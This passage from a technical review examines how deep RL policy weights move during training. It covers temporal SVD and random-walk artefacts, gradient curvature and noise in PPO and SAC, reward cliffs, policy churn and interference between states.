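Detours were severe in all three layers. The published histograms extend to ratios of 300 for MuJoCo and 500 for the Control Suite, but exclude the most extreme values and the fifth of the weights that moved least. Tang and colleagues attribute the detours mainly to noisy gradients, and a random-walk calculation supports this. If a weight moves by an independent random amount between checkpoints, its median detour ratio after $n$ steps is about $1.2\sqrt{n}$, or 37 for 1,000 steps and 53 for 2,000. About 7% of the weights in a 1,000-step walk have ratios above 300. Saving a random walk four times as often doubles the typical ratio, so detour ratios from different studies aren't comparable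 unless their checkpoint intervals match.

An agent can learn even when its parameters take large detours. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 steps of length 1, and 5% of each step's length points in a consistent direction while the rest is random. The consistent part adds up to 50 units and the random part to about 32, so the policy ends about 59 units from its start. The path is about 17 times as long as this displacement, but most of the displacement comes from the consistent part.

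### Temporal SVD, step by step

To look for consistent directions, Tang and colleagues applied SVD to the whole path, a method they call temporal SVD. They wrote the $n$ saved policies as the rows of a matrix $\Theta$ with one column per weight, usually more than 100,000 columns, and factored it:

$$\Theta = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad \theta_i = \sum_k u_{i,k}\, \sigma_k\, v_k$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction in weight space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the weights. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the overall size of the path's component along that direction. The number $u_{i,k}$ is the position of policy $i$ along direction $k$, so column $k$ of $U$ shows how that position changed during training.

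To measure concentration, they added up the largest singular values and divided by the sum of all of them:

$$a_k = \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d}$$

where $d$ is the smaller of the number of checkpoints and the number of weights. They then counted how many directions it takes for $a_k$ to reach thresholds between 50% and 99%. Up to the 80% threshold, the count stayed close to zero on a scale of more than 800 directions. The concentration was strongest in the second layer and increased as training went on.

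The first curve in $U$ rose or fell almost monotonically, with a detour ratio of about 1. The others looked like waves, generally with higher frequencies for smaller singular values. Tang and colleagues concluded that policies advance along very few major directions and oscillate in all the minor ones. They also thought the first two curves were strongly correlated with performance. They called the wave pattern surprising and said they had no theory to explain it.

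### A random walk gives the same picture

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) had already developed a theory that explains much of the pattern. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, they derived what principal component analysis (PCA) gives for a path with no preferred direction. PCA is SVD after subtracting the average row from every row of the matrix.

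Their path is a random walk, in which each position is the previous position plus an independent random step. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost exactly perpendicular. The overlap between two positions then depends only on how many steps they share. The components therefore reflect the order of the checkpoints and contain almost no information about the individual steps. In a long walk, component $k$ accounts for a fixed share of the variance,

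$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

and the position along it follows a cosine, $\cos(\pi k t / n)$, where $t$ counts the steps. The first component has 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components together have about 95%, and 66 have about 99%. The first cosine is half a wave and so changes monotonically, the second is a full wave, and each later one adds another half.

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these formulas closely. The result also holds when step sizes differ between dimensions, and momentum does not change the shares in the limit of a long walk. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the rest look like those of a walk without drift.

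Tang and colleagues highlighted that frequencies are inversely proportional to singular values, and the formulas also reproduce this. In a random walk, the variance of component $k$ falls as $1/k^2$, so its singular value falls as $1/k$, while its frequency rises in proportion to $k$.

Real training also pulls the weights towards lower loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this as a random walk on a bowl-shaped loss. The path looks like an ordinary random walk until the pull balances the noise, and after that the weights wander at a nearly fixed distance from the minimum. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the flattest directions dominate the leading principal components of the path. The main directions of a path can therefore differ from the high-curvature directions in which single gradients tend to concentrate.

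They compared the theory with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, which they trained for 150,000 steps. Its spectrum resembled that of a random walk with a large drift. The first component was larger than in a pure random walk, and the others had about the predicted sizes. The network had learned, since it reached 71% accuracy on a classification task with a thousand classes. Wave-like components can therefore appear when a network learns successfully, but their presence doesn't show that it has learned.

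Researchers in other fields have made the same mistake. In economics, Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few components account for nearly all the variation in large sets of drifting series that have no common cause, and that standard tests then support the false finding. Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, found a similar effect in series with a weak pull back towards an average. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) gives an example with 100 unrelated series, only some of which drift. With 100 observations of each, three components appear to account for 38% of the variance. Neuroscientists call the waves phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that each component usually has its own frequency, and that components with lower frequencies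 explain more variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, stress that a simple, intuitive reading of such components can mislead.

### The effect of not subtracting the mean

Unlike PCA, temporal SVD does not subtract the average from the matrix, so each row contains a policy's full weights, including any part that never changed. The first direction can therefore describe where the weights are rather than how they move.

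The three-weight network from the first section shows the problem. The first direction of its raw checkpoint matrix lies within four degrees of the average weight vector and accounts for 88% of the matrix's sum of squares. This direction gives weight C a value of 0.31, although C stayed at 0.2 throughout.

*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) proves for data in general that the first direction is close to the mean if the squared length of the mean is large compared with the spread of the data divided by the number of rows. If the mean also lies along the direction of greatest spread, centring leaves all the directions $v_k$ unchanged. It alters only the first curve in $U$ and the first singular value, which absorbs the effect of the mean. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) also bounds how far the first direction can lie from the mean.

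This affects the reported concentration. Tang and colleagues add up singular values rather than their squares, so their figures are not directly comparable with the variance shares of a random walk. By their measure, about 27 directions account for 50% of the total in a centred random walk of 1,000 steps, and about 270 account for 80%, far more than they found. But if the same walk takes place in a network whose weight norm is 20, ends 2 units from where it began and is not centred, the first direction alone accounts for about 80%. The measured concentration would also rise during training if the weights grew or the steps shrank, even if the movement stayed completely random. The greater concentration in later periods may therefore be unrelated to the number of directions in which the policy was learning.

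Leaving the mean in also changes the curves. If the weights start at $\theta_0$ and a random walk carries them a typical distance $D$, the calculation behind the cosines can be repeated without centring. With time $t$ running from 0 to 1, the curves become

$$u_k(t) \propto \cos\left(\omega_k(1 - t)\right), \qquad \omega_k \tan \omega_k = \frac{D^2}{\lVert \theta_0 \rVert^2}$$

where $\omega_k$ is the $k$-th positive solution. The first solution is always below $\pi/2$, so the first curve is monotonic for any random walk, however far it goes. The detour ratios of the other curves depend only on how far the walk goes compared with the starting norm. The table compares two such walks with the measured ratios for an image-based walking task and for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

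| Direction | Walker-walk (RAD) | Short random walk | Hopper (TD3) | Long random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1 | 2.76 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,048 | no finite value | 5.68 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.02 | 3 | 5.94 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 164 | no finite value | 12.89 | 11.3 |

The short walk covers a distance much smaller than the starting norm. Its third and fifth curves end where they began, so their final change is zero. This explains why the third direction for walker-walk has a ratio of 1,048 and the fourth only 3. The ratio of 1,048 comes from a smooth wave that ended very close to its starting height, not from erratic movement in that direction.

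For the long walk, $D^2$ is 60 times the squared starting norm, a value chosen here to fit Hopper. This one value reproduces all five ratios quite well. The other MuJoCo tasks in the analysis (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant) have similar ratios, between 2.7 and 2.9 for the second direction and between 12 and 15 for the fifth. The study does not report weight norms, so it is unclear whether the policies moved that far.

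The match does not prove that the policies moved at random. A path with real drift would also have a monotonic first curve, and the ResNet-50 result shows that a network can learn a great deal while producing waves like those of a random walk. But detour ratios of this kind cannot distinguish directed movement from accumulated noise. The correlation with performance is also weak evidence, because returns rise during successful training and so correlate with any other quantity that changes steadily.

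### Rebuilding policies from a few directions

The SVD curves concern only the weights. Tang and colleagues also tested behaviour, and a random walk can't explain those results so easily. They rebuilt each policy from its first $r$ directions,

$$\tilde{\theta}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_{i,k}\, \sigma_k\, v_k$$

and compared its return with the original's. The table gives the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, for RAD policies from the first period of training. The maximum return on these tasks is 1,000.

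| Directions kept | Cartpole-swingup | Finger-spin | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 63 | 85 |
| 2 | 37 | 7 | 72 |
| 8 | 33 | 6 | 55 |
| 32 | 29 | 6 | 61 |
| 128 | 28 | 6 | 57 |

Two directions were usually almost as good as 128. In finger-spin, where the agent has to keep an object spinning, adding the second direction reduced the average difference from 63 to 7. Walker-walk policies rebuilt from two directions scored 61 points higher than the originals on average. Individual policies could still fail badly. In the second period of finger-spin, one policy rebuilt from 128 directions lost 408 points.

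Because the mean was not subtracted from the matrix, a policy rebuilt from one direction is roughly a rescaled copy of the average policy in that period. Policies rebuilt from two directions move roughly along a straight line over the period, apart from a change in scale. Later directions add progressively faster oscillations, so leaving them out smooths the path over time, much as averaging neighbouring checkpoints would. Averaging removes noise, which could explain why some rebuilt policies did better.

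The test therefore suggests that much of the short-term fluctuation in the weights has little effect on average return. It does not show that the retained major directions are special, because removing an equal amount of movement in randomly chosen directions might do as little harm. The tables also give no noise level, such as the difference in return between two evaluations of the same unmodified policy, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference of about 57 points in walker-walk comes from the rebuilding.

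### Trimming and boosting the path

Tang and colleagues turned their findings into a training method called Policy Path Trimming and Boosting. During training, the program saves the policy every 25 updates and keeps the latest 2,000 copies in MuJoCo or 1,000 in the Control Suite. At much longer intervals it applies temporal SVD to these copies and changes the current policy in two ways. Trimming discards all but the first 8 to 64 directions. Boosting pushes the policy further along the first two, by adding a fraction $p_b$ of the change across the saved window:

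$$\hat{u}_{n,k} = u_{n,k} + p_b\,(u_{n,k} - u_{1,k}), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

The agent then continues training from the modified weights. The method takes about ten lines of code and adds less than 5% to the training time.

The conference version also tests it on DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of values, in MinAtar, a set of simplified video games. The table gives average scores over six runs. For TD3 and RAD, the score is the best average return at any evaluation during training, and the RAD scores are after 500,000 steps.

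| Algorithm and task | Base score | With trimming and boosting |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 10,548 ± 357 | 11,103 ± 60 |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,394 ± 59 | 3,420 ± 54 |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3,406 ± 436 | 4,385 ± 164 |
| TD3, Ant | 4,177 ± 451 | 5,147 ± 449 |
| RAD, finger-spin | 898 ± 55 | 970 ± 5 |
| RAD, walker-walk | 923 ± 9 | 940 ± 6 |
| RAD, cartpole-swingup | 836 ± 12 | 860 ± 9 |
| RAD, cheetah-run | 574 ± 13 | 605 ± 10 |
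| DoubleDQN, Space Invaders | 77.6 ± 6.9 | 99.1 ± 6.8 |
| DoubleDQN, Seaquest | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 25.4 ± 4.4 |
| DoubleDQN, Breakout | 28.9 ± 4.0 | 32.3 ± 2.9 |

All eleven scores improved, though the gain for Hopper was smaller than the stated error. RAD benefited more early in training, with a combined score 34% higher after 100,000 steps but only 5% higher after 500,000. For TD3, the combined score rose by 14% and the average return over all of training rose by 24%.

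Tuning may account for part of the gains with TD3 and RAD. For each task with these algorithms, Tang and colleagues tried four settings for the number of directions and chose the boost from three values, while the base algorithms kept their recommended settings. The DoubleDQN runs used one setting throughout.

The gains also do not require the first few directions to have a special role in learning. Trimming smooths the recent path and boosting extrapolates its slow trend, and either could help in any noisy training process. Tang and colleagues compare the method to momentum and to techniques that partly reset a network. Since the first direction may be close to the average weight vector, boosting along it may also increase the overall size of the network's weights. Comparing the method with plain weight averaging, and with averaging plus extrapolation, would show whether the SVD adds anything.

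The conference version adds less to a general account of weight paths than its scores suggest. It does not analyse DoubleDQN's weight path or test PPO, which Tang and colleagues say may have a very different path because it learns only from current experience. It does extend the range with behaviour-cloning runs. Those policies also followed low-dimensional paths by this analysis, although their data never changed, so whatever temporal SVD detects is not specific to reinforcement learning. The waves in the cloned policies seemed to shrink during training, unlike those in the RL agents, possibly because the cloned policies' net movement slowed as they converged. A random walk with shrinking steps also produces waves that flatten over time.

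### Predicting future weights with a transformer

If weight paths are regular, it might be possible to predict them and skip some of the training. Tang (2025) tried this with PPO in *Can We Optimize Deep RL Policy Weights as Trajectory Modeling?*, using a transformer that predicts the next policy in a sequence from the previous ones. Most of the work was done in 2022.

The training data came from 50 PPO runs on each of two MuJoCo tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged cheetah run. The pendulum policy had two layers of 8 units, and the cheetah policy had two layers of 256. Each run supplied 2,000 or 5,000 saved policies. Since a full set of weights was too large an input, Tang used temporal SVD to reduce each policy to a short list of coordinates. The transformer received only these coordinates, with no rewards, observations or gradients. Tang converted each prediction back into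 a working policy by multiplying the predicted coordinates by the singular values and directions.

The transformer's error in predicting weights grew with the number of steps ahead, but the error in the predicted policies' returns stayed roughly level. Over ten steps, these returns were close to those of the real policies. Tang concludes that the transformer captured the general trend of improvement and that small differences in weights may not affect performance.

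These results are hard to interpret without a simpler forecast for comparison. Ten steps is at most half a percent of a saved path, and a forecast of no change might do nearly as well over such a short stretch. Another problem is that the SVD, as the paper describes it, covers the whole sequence of policies, so the coordinates of an early policy depend on weights the agent had not yet reached. For a random walk, the leading coordinates computed this way are smooth cosines, which a transformer could learn to continue even though the walk's next step is unpredictable. A fair test would compute the directions only from past checkpoints, apply the model to runs it had not trained on, and compare its forecasts with a straight-line extrapolation.

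The experiment shows that compressed PPO weights can still yield policies with about the right returns. But Tang does not report PPO's detour ratios or singular values, so it is unknown how PPO's path compares with those of TD3 and RAD.

### The missing control

Weights move by unequal amounts. This was measured directly, and neither the random-walk theory nor the lack of centring undermines it, though its cause is uncertain. The weights also take long detours, but noise alone produces detours of similar size. The rebuilding test shows that policies can keep most of their return after losing much of the short-term fluctuation in their weights. The most interesting claim, that learning proceeds along a few special directions while the weights merely oscillate in the others, still needs a control.

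The simplest check is to repeat the analysis on the differences between successive observations, as Onatski and Wang recommend for economic data. For a policy, these differences are the steps between checkpoints. Summing steps produces the artificial concentration, which is absent from the individual steps of a random walk. With 1,000 equally large independent steps in a very high-dimensional space, each principal direction accounts for about 0.1% of the squared movement. If a handful of directions still dominated a policy's steps, that would be good evidence of structure. In a related approach, *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?* (2026) applies SVD to recent policy updates to choose where to search next, and recomputes the directions throughout training.

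An artificial path with known properties would provide a more direct comparison. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression in language models, built such paths by shuffling the step lengths of a real optimization path and giving each step a random direction. For its smaller models, the real paths needed 82% to 89% as many dimensions as the artificial ones to account for 99% of the variance, so a random walk would produce much of their apparent simplicity.

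For policy networks, completely random directions would be too crude a comparison, because some layers and weights move far more than others. A better version would keep the real steps but reverse a random half of them. This preserves the size and pattern of each step but removes any consistent progress. A researcher could then centre both paths, run the same SVD on each and compare the results. Repeating this with many random reversals would show how much the results vary by chance.

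Even without SVD, the same idea gives a simple measure of directed movement:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \theta_n - \theta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lVert \theta_{i+1} - \theta_i \rVert^2}$$

$R$ is about 1 for a random walk and equals the number of steps for equal steps in a straight line. In the earlier example, where only 5% of each step's length was consistent, $R$ is 3.5. $R$ is most useful when the checkpoints are far enough apart that Adam's momentum, which lasts about ten updates, does not make neighbouring steps similar. The same checks apply to language models when a series of checkpoints is used to claim that the change is nearly rank-1, meaning nearly all along a single direction.

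These tests could show that the movement is directed, but not that the direction matters for behaviour. A test of whether it matters should take the directions from one part of training and test them on a later part, with random changes of the same size as a comparison. Separate evidence indicates that useful policies need far fewer dimensions than their networks have weights. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) compressed the parameters of control policies by up to five orders of magnitude while retaining most of the range of behaviour. They conjecture that the number of dimensions needed depends on the complexity of the environment, not the size of the network. Their result concerns the set of policies a network can represent, so an agent could still take a long and winding path through that set.

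## Where single updates point and how much behaviour they change

SVD of a whole path mixes the effects of many thousands of updates. A more direct approach is to calculate the gradient at one checkpoint and compare it with the shape of the loss around that checkpoint's weights. The loss is the training objective, written so that lower is better.

### Steep and flat directions

The Hessian gives the curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. It is a square table with one row and one column per weight:

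$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

The eigenvectors of this table are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. For example, the loss $L = 50a^2 + 0.5b^2$ has a curvature of 100 along weight $a$ and 1 along weight $b$.

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* examines the directions of highest curvature in PPO and SAC agents on twelve control tasks, with ten random seeds per task. The Hessian of a network with 140,000 weights has almost 20 billion entries, so the researchers used the Lanczos method, which finds the top eigenvectors without building the full matrix. They estimated the curvature from a million state-action pairs for PPO and from the whole replay buffer for SAC. In the PPO spectra they show, a few eigenvalues are large and nearly all the others are close to zero.

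They then measured how much of the gradient lies in the 100 steepest directions. If the rows of the matrix $P$ are those eigenvectors and $g$ is the gradient, the fraction is

$$S_{\text{frac}} = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

The fraction is 1 if the gradient lies entirely within the 100 directions and 0 if the gradient is at right angles to all of them. For a gradient in a random direction, the fraction would average 100 divided by the number of weights. The paper plots the measured fractions but does not list their values.

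| Network | Weights (about) | Chance level | Measured fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO actor | 5,000 | 0.02 | Well above chance, often higher after the initial phase |
| PPO critic | 5,000 | 0.02 | Much higher than the actor's |
| SAC actor | 70,000 | 0.0014 | Often higher than the PPO actor's, highest at the start |
| SAC critic | 140,000 | 0.0007 | Much higher than the actor's |

Even a moderate fraction means that the gradient is strongly concentrated. If half of a PPO actor's squared gradient lay in the 100 directions, each of them would hold, on average, 49 times as much as a direction outside them. The researchers suggest that SAC's actor has the higher fraction because its replay buffer makes the training data change slowly, as in supervised learning. They also trained 100 agents with randomly chosen settings for each algorithm on two of the tasks. The critics' fractions stayed very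 high, while those of PPO's actor varied widely.

Weights can make most of their progress outside the steep directions even when a high fraction of the gradient lies in them. In the two-weight example, the gradient at $a = b = 1$ is (100, 1), so 99.99% of its squared length lies along $a$, although both weights are equally far from their best values. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.0199, $a$ overshoots zero at every update and ends up only 1% closer. After 100 updates it has travelled 126 units to get 0.63 closer to zero, a detour ratio of 199. Weight $b$ has moved 0.87 units straight towards zero, so it has made more progress than $a$, although the gradient still points almost entirely along $a$. Steep directions, along with noise, could therefore explain some of the long detours in real agents.

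The fraction also describes gradients rather than Adam's rescaled steps, which may lie less within the steep directions.

### How the steep directions drift

To find out whether the steep directions stay the same, the researchers compared the 100 directions at 100,000 steps of experience with those at later times, up to 500,000 steps. They used the overlap

$$S_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert P^{(t_1)} v_i^{(t_2)} \right\rVert^2$$

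where $k = 100$, $P^{(t_1)}$ contains the early directions and $v_i^{(t_2)}$ is the $i$-th direction at the later time. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, even if the individual eigenvectors have changed places. For two random subspaces it would equal the chance levels in the table.

The overlap fell as the two times moved further apart, but it was still considerable after 400,000 steps. It was often higher for critics than for actors, especially in SAC. In the longer SAC runs it dropped slightly at about 1.1 million steps. The replay buffer holds a million steps, so by then new experience had replaced everything the agent had stored at 100,000 steps. This suggests that the steep directions depend on the training data as well as the network. The overlap after 50,000 steps varied a lot between agents with random settings, so the steep directions may not change slowly in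 every agent.

### Noisy gradients

PPO typically estimates its gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested how good these estimates are for PPO and for TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. At several points in training, they approximated the true gradient from up to ten million state-action pairs and measured the cosine of the angle between it and estimates from smaller samples. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

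With 2,000 pairs, gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The correlation was lower on Humanoid, the hardest of the three tasks, and fell as training went on, though the agents kept improving. The steps the algorithms computed from these estimates were similarly unreliable.

They also compared repeated estimates with each other, which gives lower numbers. If each estimate is the true gradient plus independent noise, and the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to the gradient and to one another, then

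$$\cos(\text{estimate}, \text{estimate}') \approx \cos(\text{estimate}, \text{true gradient})^2$$

Two estimates with a cosine of 0.04 would therefore each have a cosine of about 0.2 with the true gradient. This is an angle of 78 degrees, which is far better than chance in a network with thousands of weights. An agent can learn from such estimates because small consistent steps add up, as in the earlier example of a mostly random path. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) repeated the comparison with 30 estimates per checkpoint on Hopper and noted that PPO solved the task despite the noise. More accurate gradients don't always go with better learning. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), the better-performing PPO agents on Reacher, a simulated arm, had worse gradient estimates.

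Noise and curvature seem to be related. In *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces*, the steep directions usually contained only slightly less of the gradient from an ordinary small batch than of a precise gradient. If small-batch gradients are mostly noise, as Ilyas and colleagues found, then much of that noise must lie in the steep directions. This is plausible because changing the weights in those directions strongly affects the network's output, so differences between batches strongly affect the gradient there. Keeping only the steep part of a gradient would then be a poor way to separate learning from noise. However, the two studies used different networks and settings, so this needs a direct test.

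Part of the noise comes from the critic. On Walker2d, Ilyas and colleagues found that the critic fitted its training targets well, but its predictions differed from the actual returns by about 50%. Replacing it with a much more accurate value function made the gradient estimates far less noisy. Even the inaccurate critic helped, since agents without one earned almost ten times less reward.

Some of the noise in updates comes from which actions the agent draws. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a bandit problem with one correct action and several equally likely wrong ones. When the agent draws a wrong action, the update lowers that action's logit relative to the other wrong actions. This shifts probability among the wrong actions without helping the correct one, so the movement is perpendicular to the true gradient. The paper proves that halving the weight of updates from wrong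 actions cuts the variance of this perpendicular movement to a quarter and leaves the expected direction unchanged.

### Outliers in the gradient

Averaging removes noise slowly if a few samples are far larger than the rest. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) measured how common such outliers are in PPO on eight MuJoCo tasks. Its main measure was the kurtosis of the gradient norms, which is high when a few values lie very far from the average. The gradients of both actor and critic became more heavy-tailed (more prone to outliers) as training went on.

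The source of the outliers changes over PPO's successive updates on a batch. At the first update, they come from the advantages, mainly negative ones, which occur when an action did much worse than the critic predicted. By later updates, the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and these ratios also produce outliers.

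Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves that have the same centre. If the new policy's spread $\sigma_1$ is larger than the old policy's spread $\sigma_2$, the chance of a ratio above $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}$$

A new spread 10% larger gives $\alpha = 5.8$. If it is 50% larger, $\alpha$ is 1.8, and the ratio has infinite variance.

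The outliers appear to harm learning. Limiting the size of negative advantages improved performance on five of the eight tasks, though Garg and colleagues tuned the limit separately for each task. When they removed all of PPO's clipping, doubling or tripling the number of passes over each batch produced more extreme ratios, less stable training and lower rewards. Replacing the ordinary average of gradients with one that resists outliers brought the unclipped version close to standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks. They conclude that PPO's clipping works mainly by limiting outliers.

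Outlier gradients also shrink Adam's later steps. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1 until one batch gives a gradient of 100. With Adam's usual settings and no clipping, that update is only 3.3 times as large as normal. But the outlier stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients, so fifty updates later the steps are about a third of their normal size, and they take a few thousand updates to recover.

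### Reward cliffs

Moving the weights along the gradient can suddenly lower the agent's return. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the return around trained PPO policies in 27 popular environments. They moved the weights in random directions and along precise gradient estimates, each based on a million steps of experience. The return often changed much faster along the gradient than in random directions. Sometimes it rose briefly along the gradient and then collapsed, a pattern they call a cliff. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment.

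The random directions and the gradient had different scales in these plots, which could exaggerate the contrast. In a single-scale comparison on InvertedDoublePendulum, a balancing task, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction. Two weight changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects even if they lie along the same line.

Sullivan and colleagues then tested whether cliffs affect training. They counted a checkpoint as a cliff if its return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient and the drop was large compared with the range of returns in that environment. They briefly continued training from 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others, using PPO or A2C (advantage actor-critic), a related algorithm that does not clip the probability ratio. The table shows the average change in return for four of the eight settings.

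| Steps per update | Learning rate | A2C at cliffs | A2C elsewhere | PPO at cliffs | PPO elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4.0% | +2.3% | −0.01% | −0.03% |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5% | +1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |

A2C lost reward at cliffs in all eight settings and gained reward at other checkpoints in seven. PPO's return hardly changed at either. Sullivan and colleagues take this difference as evidence that PPO handles cliffs better, but PPO's return may have stayed stable only because PPO changed its policy very little. They also chose some settings to make the cliffs visible, so the results do not show how often well-tuned agents lose reward at cliffs.

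With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 5,000 weights, an Adam update that moves every weight by the full learning rate covers a distance of $0.0003 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 0.02$. Two such updates would cover the distance of 0.04 to the cliff if they pointed exactly along the true gradient. Noise makes real updates point mostly in other directions, which may accidentally protect the agent to some extent.

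*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* offers an explanation for cliffs. The gradient tends to lie in directions of high curvature, so the loss changes abruptly along it, and the return probably does too. However, the loss is not always closely linked to the return. Ilyas and colleagues found that PPO's training objective and the true reward agreed early in training on Humanoid, but later the direction that improved the objective lowered the reward, even when they estimated both from large samples.

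### Policy churn

The return is an average over whole episodes, so it can stay the same while the agent's choices change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that choose the action with the highest predicted value. They measured the share of states in which a single update changed the preferred action.

On 15 Atari games, each update changed the preferred action in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. DoubleDQN stores a million transitions, so each update, which trains on only 32 of them, changes the preferred action in roughly 90,000 stored states. Over ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Before publishing, Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states.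 The median answer was 1,000, but it takes about one.

Most of this churn doesn't improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions. In some games, such as *Skiing*, the policy had changed almost as much after one update as after 100, which suggests that many actions switch back and forth.

The agent can keep performing well because many of the switches don't matter. In *Catch*, a small game where a paddle has to meet a falling ball, late churn was concentrated in states where several actions were equally good. Switches also happen easily when predicted values are close. If two actions have predicted values of 10.00 and 9.99, lowering the first by 0.02 reverses the choice. An agent that used softmax to turn the same values into action probabilities would shift only half a percentage point of probability from the first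 action to the second. The 10% figure therefore applies to agents that always take the highest-valued action, and shouldn't be assumed for every policy network. Schaul and colleagues had only one preliminary result for actor-critic agents, which suggested high churn there too.

They ruled out several explanations. Churn stayed high when they froze the data distribution and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze the hidden layers and trained a linear output. They concluded that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. Advantage learning, which widens the gaps between action values, also reduced churn.

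Churn can be useful because it makes the agent try different actions. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time. In many games it learned well without these random actions, but its performance often collapsed if it also chose actions using a rarely updated copy of the network. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit, so the agents had much more churn than they needed for exploration.

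### How one update affects other states

Churn happens because different states share the same weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extended the idea to actors and critics, and defined churn as the change in a network's output for inputs that were not in the batch. For a small plain gradient step on a state-action pair $(s,a)$ with TD error $\delta$, the predicted value of another pair changes by approximately

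$$\Delta Q(\bar{s},\bar{a}) \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar{s},\bar{a})^\top \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

How much an update on one state changes the value of another depends on how well their gradients align. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its value in states A, B and C are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). An update on A with learning rate $\eta = 0.01$ and error $\delta = 1$ moves the weights a distance of 0.05. It raises the value of A by 0.25 and the value of B by 0.24, but leaves the value of C unchanged.

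Changes in the networks' outputs outside the batch, known as churn, can reinforce each other. A change in the critic alters the gradient that trains the actor, and a change in the actor alters the actions that the critic evaluates. Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch at each update and penalizes changes in the network's outputs on that batch. In their experiments with several kinds of algorithm, CHAIN reduced churn, improved learning and helped agents with wider or deeper networks. These results may be compatible with the finding that churn helps exploration, since agents seem to have more churn than they need. Churn may also contribute to loss of plasticity.

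An agent can't generalize unless learning about one state affects what it has learned about others. Researchers call this effect interference, although some use the word only when the effect is harmful. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes how too much interference can make training unstable. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an agent that learns one room and then another. If the agent represents the two rooms with completely separate features, learning the second can't damage or improve what it knows about the first.

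The amount of interference changes during training. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lyle, Rowland and colleagues tracked it in DQN agents on Atari games. At each checkpoint, they took a set of states, made a separate trial update on each one, and recorded how that update changed the predictions for all of them. The results form a matrix with one row per trial update. The matrix has rank 1 if every update changes the predictions in the same pattern, and full rank if each update changes only the prediction for its own state, as in a lookup table.

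In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose during training until the networks behaved more like lookup tables than they had at random initialization. In games where the agent found no reward, the rank stayed low. Lyle and colleagues' explanation is that TD learning fits the differences between successive states' values before their average level, as in the two-state example earlier in the report. The early targets therefore vary sharply from state to state, and fitting them trains the network to treat neighbouring states separately. Bengio, Pineau and Precup had also found in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) that TD learning leads to low interference, while supervised learning seems to have the opposite effect.

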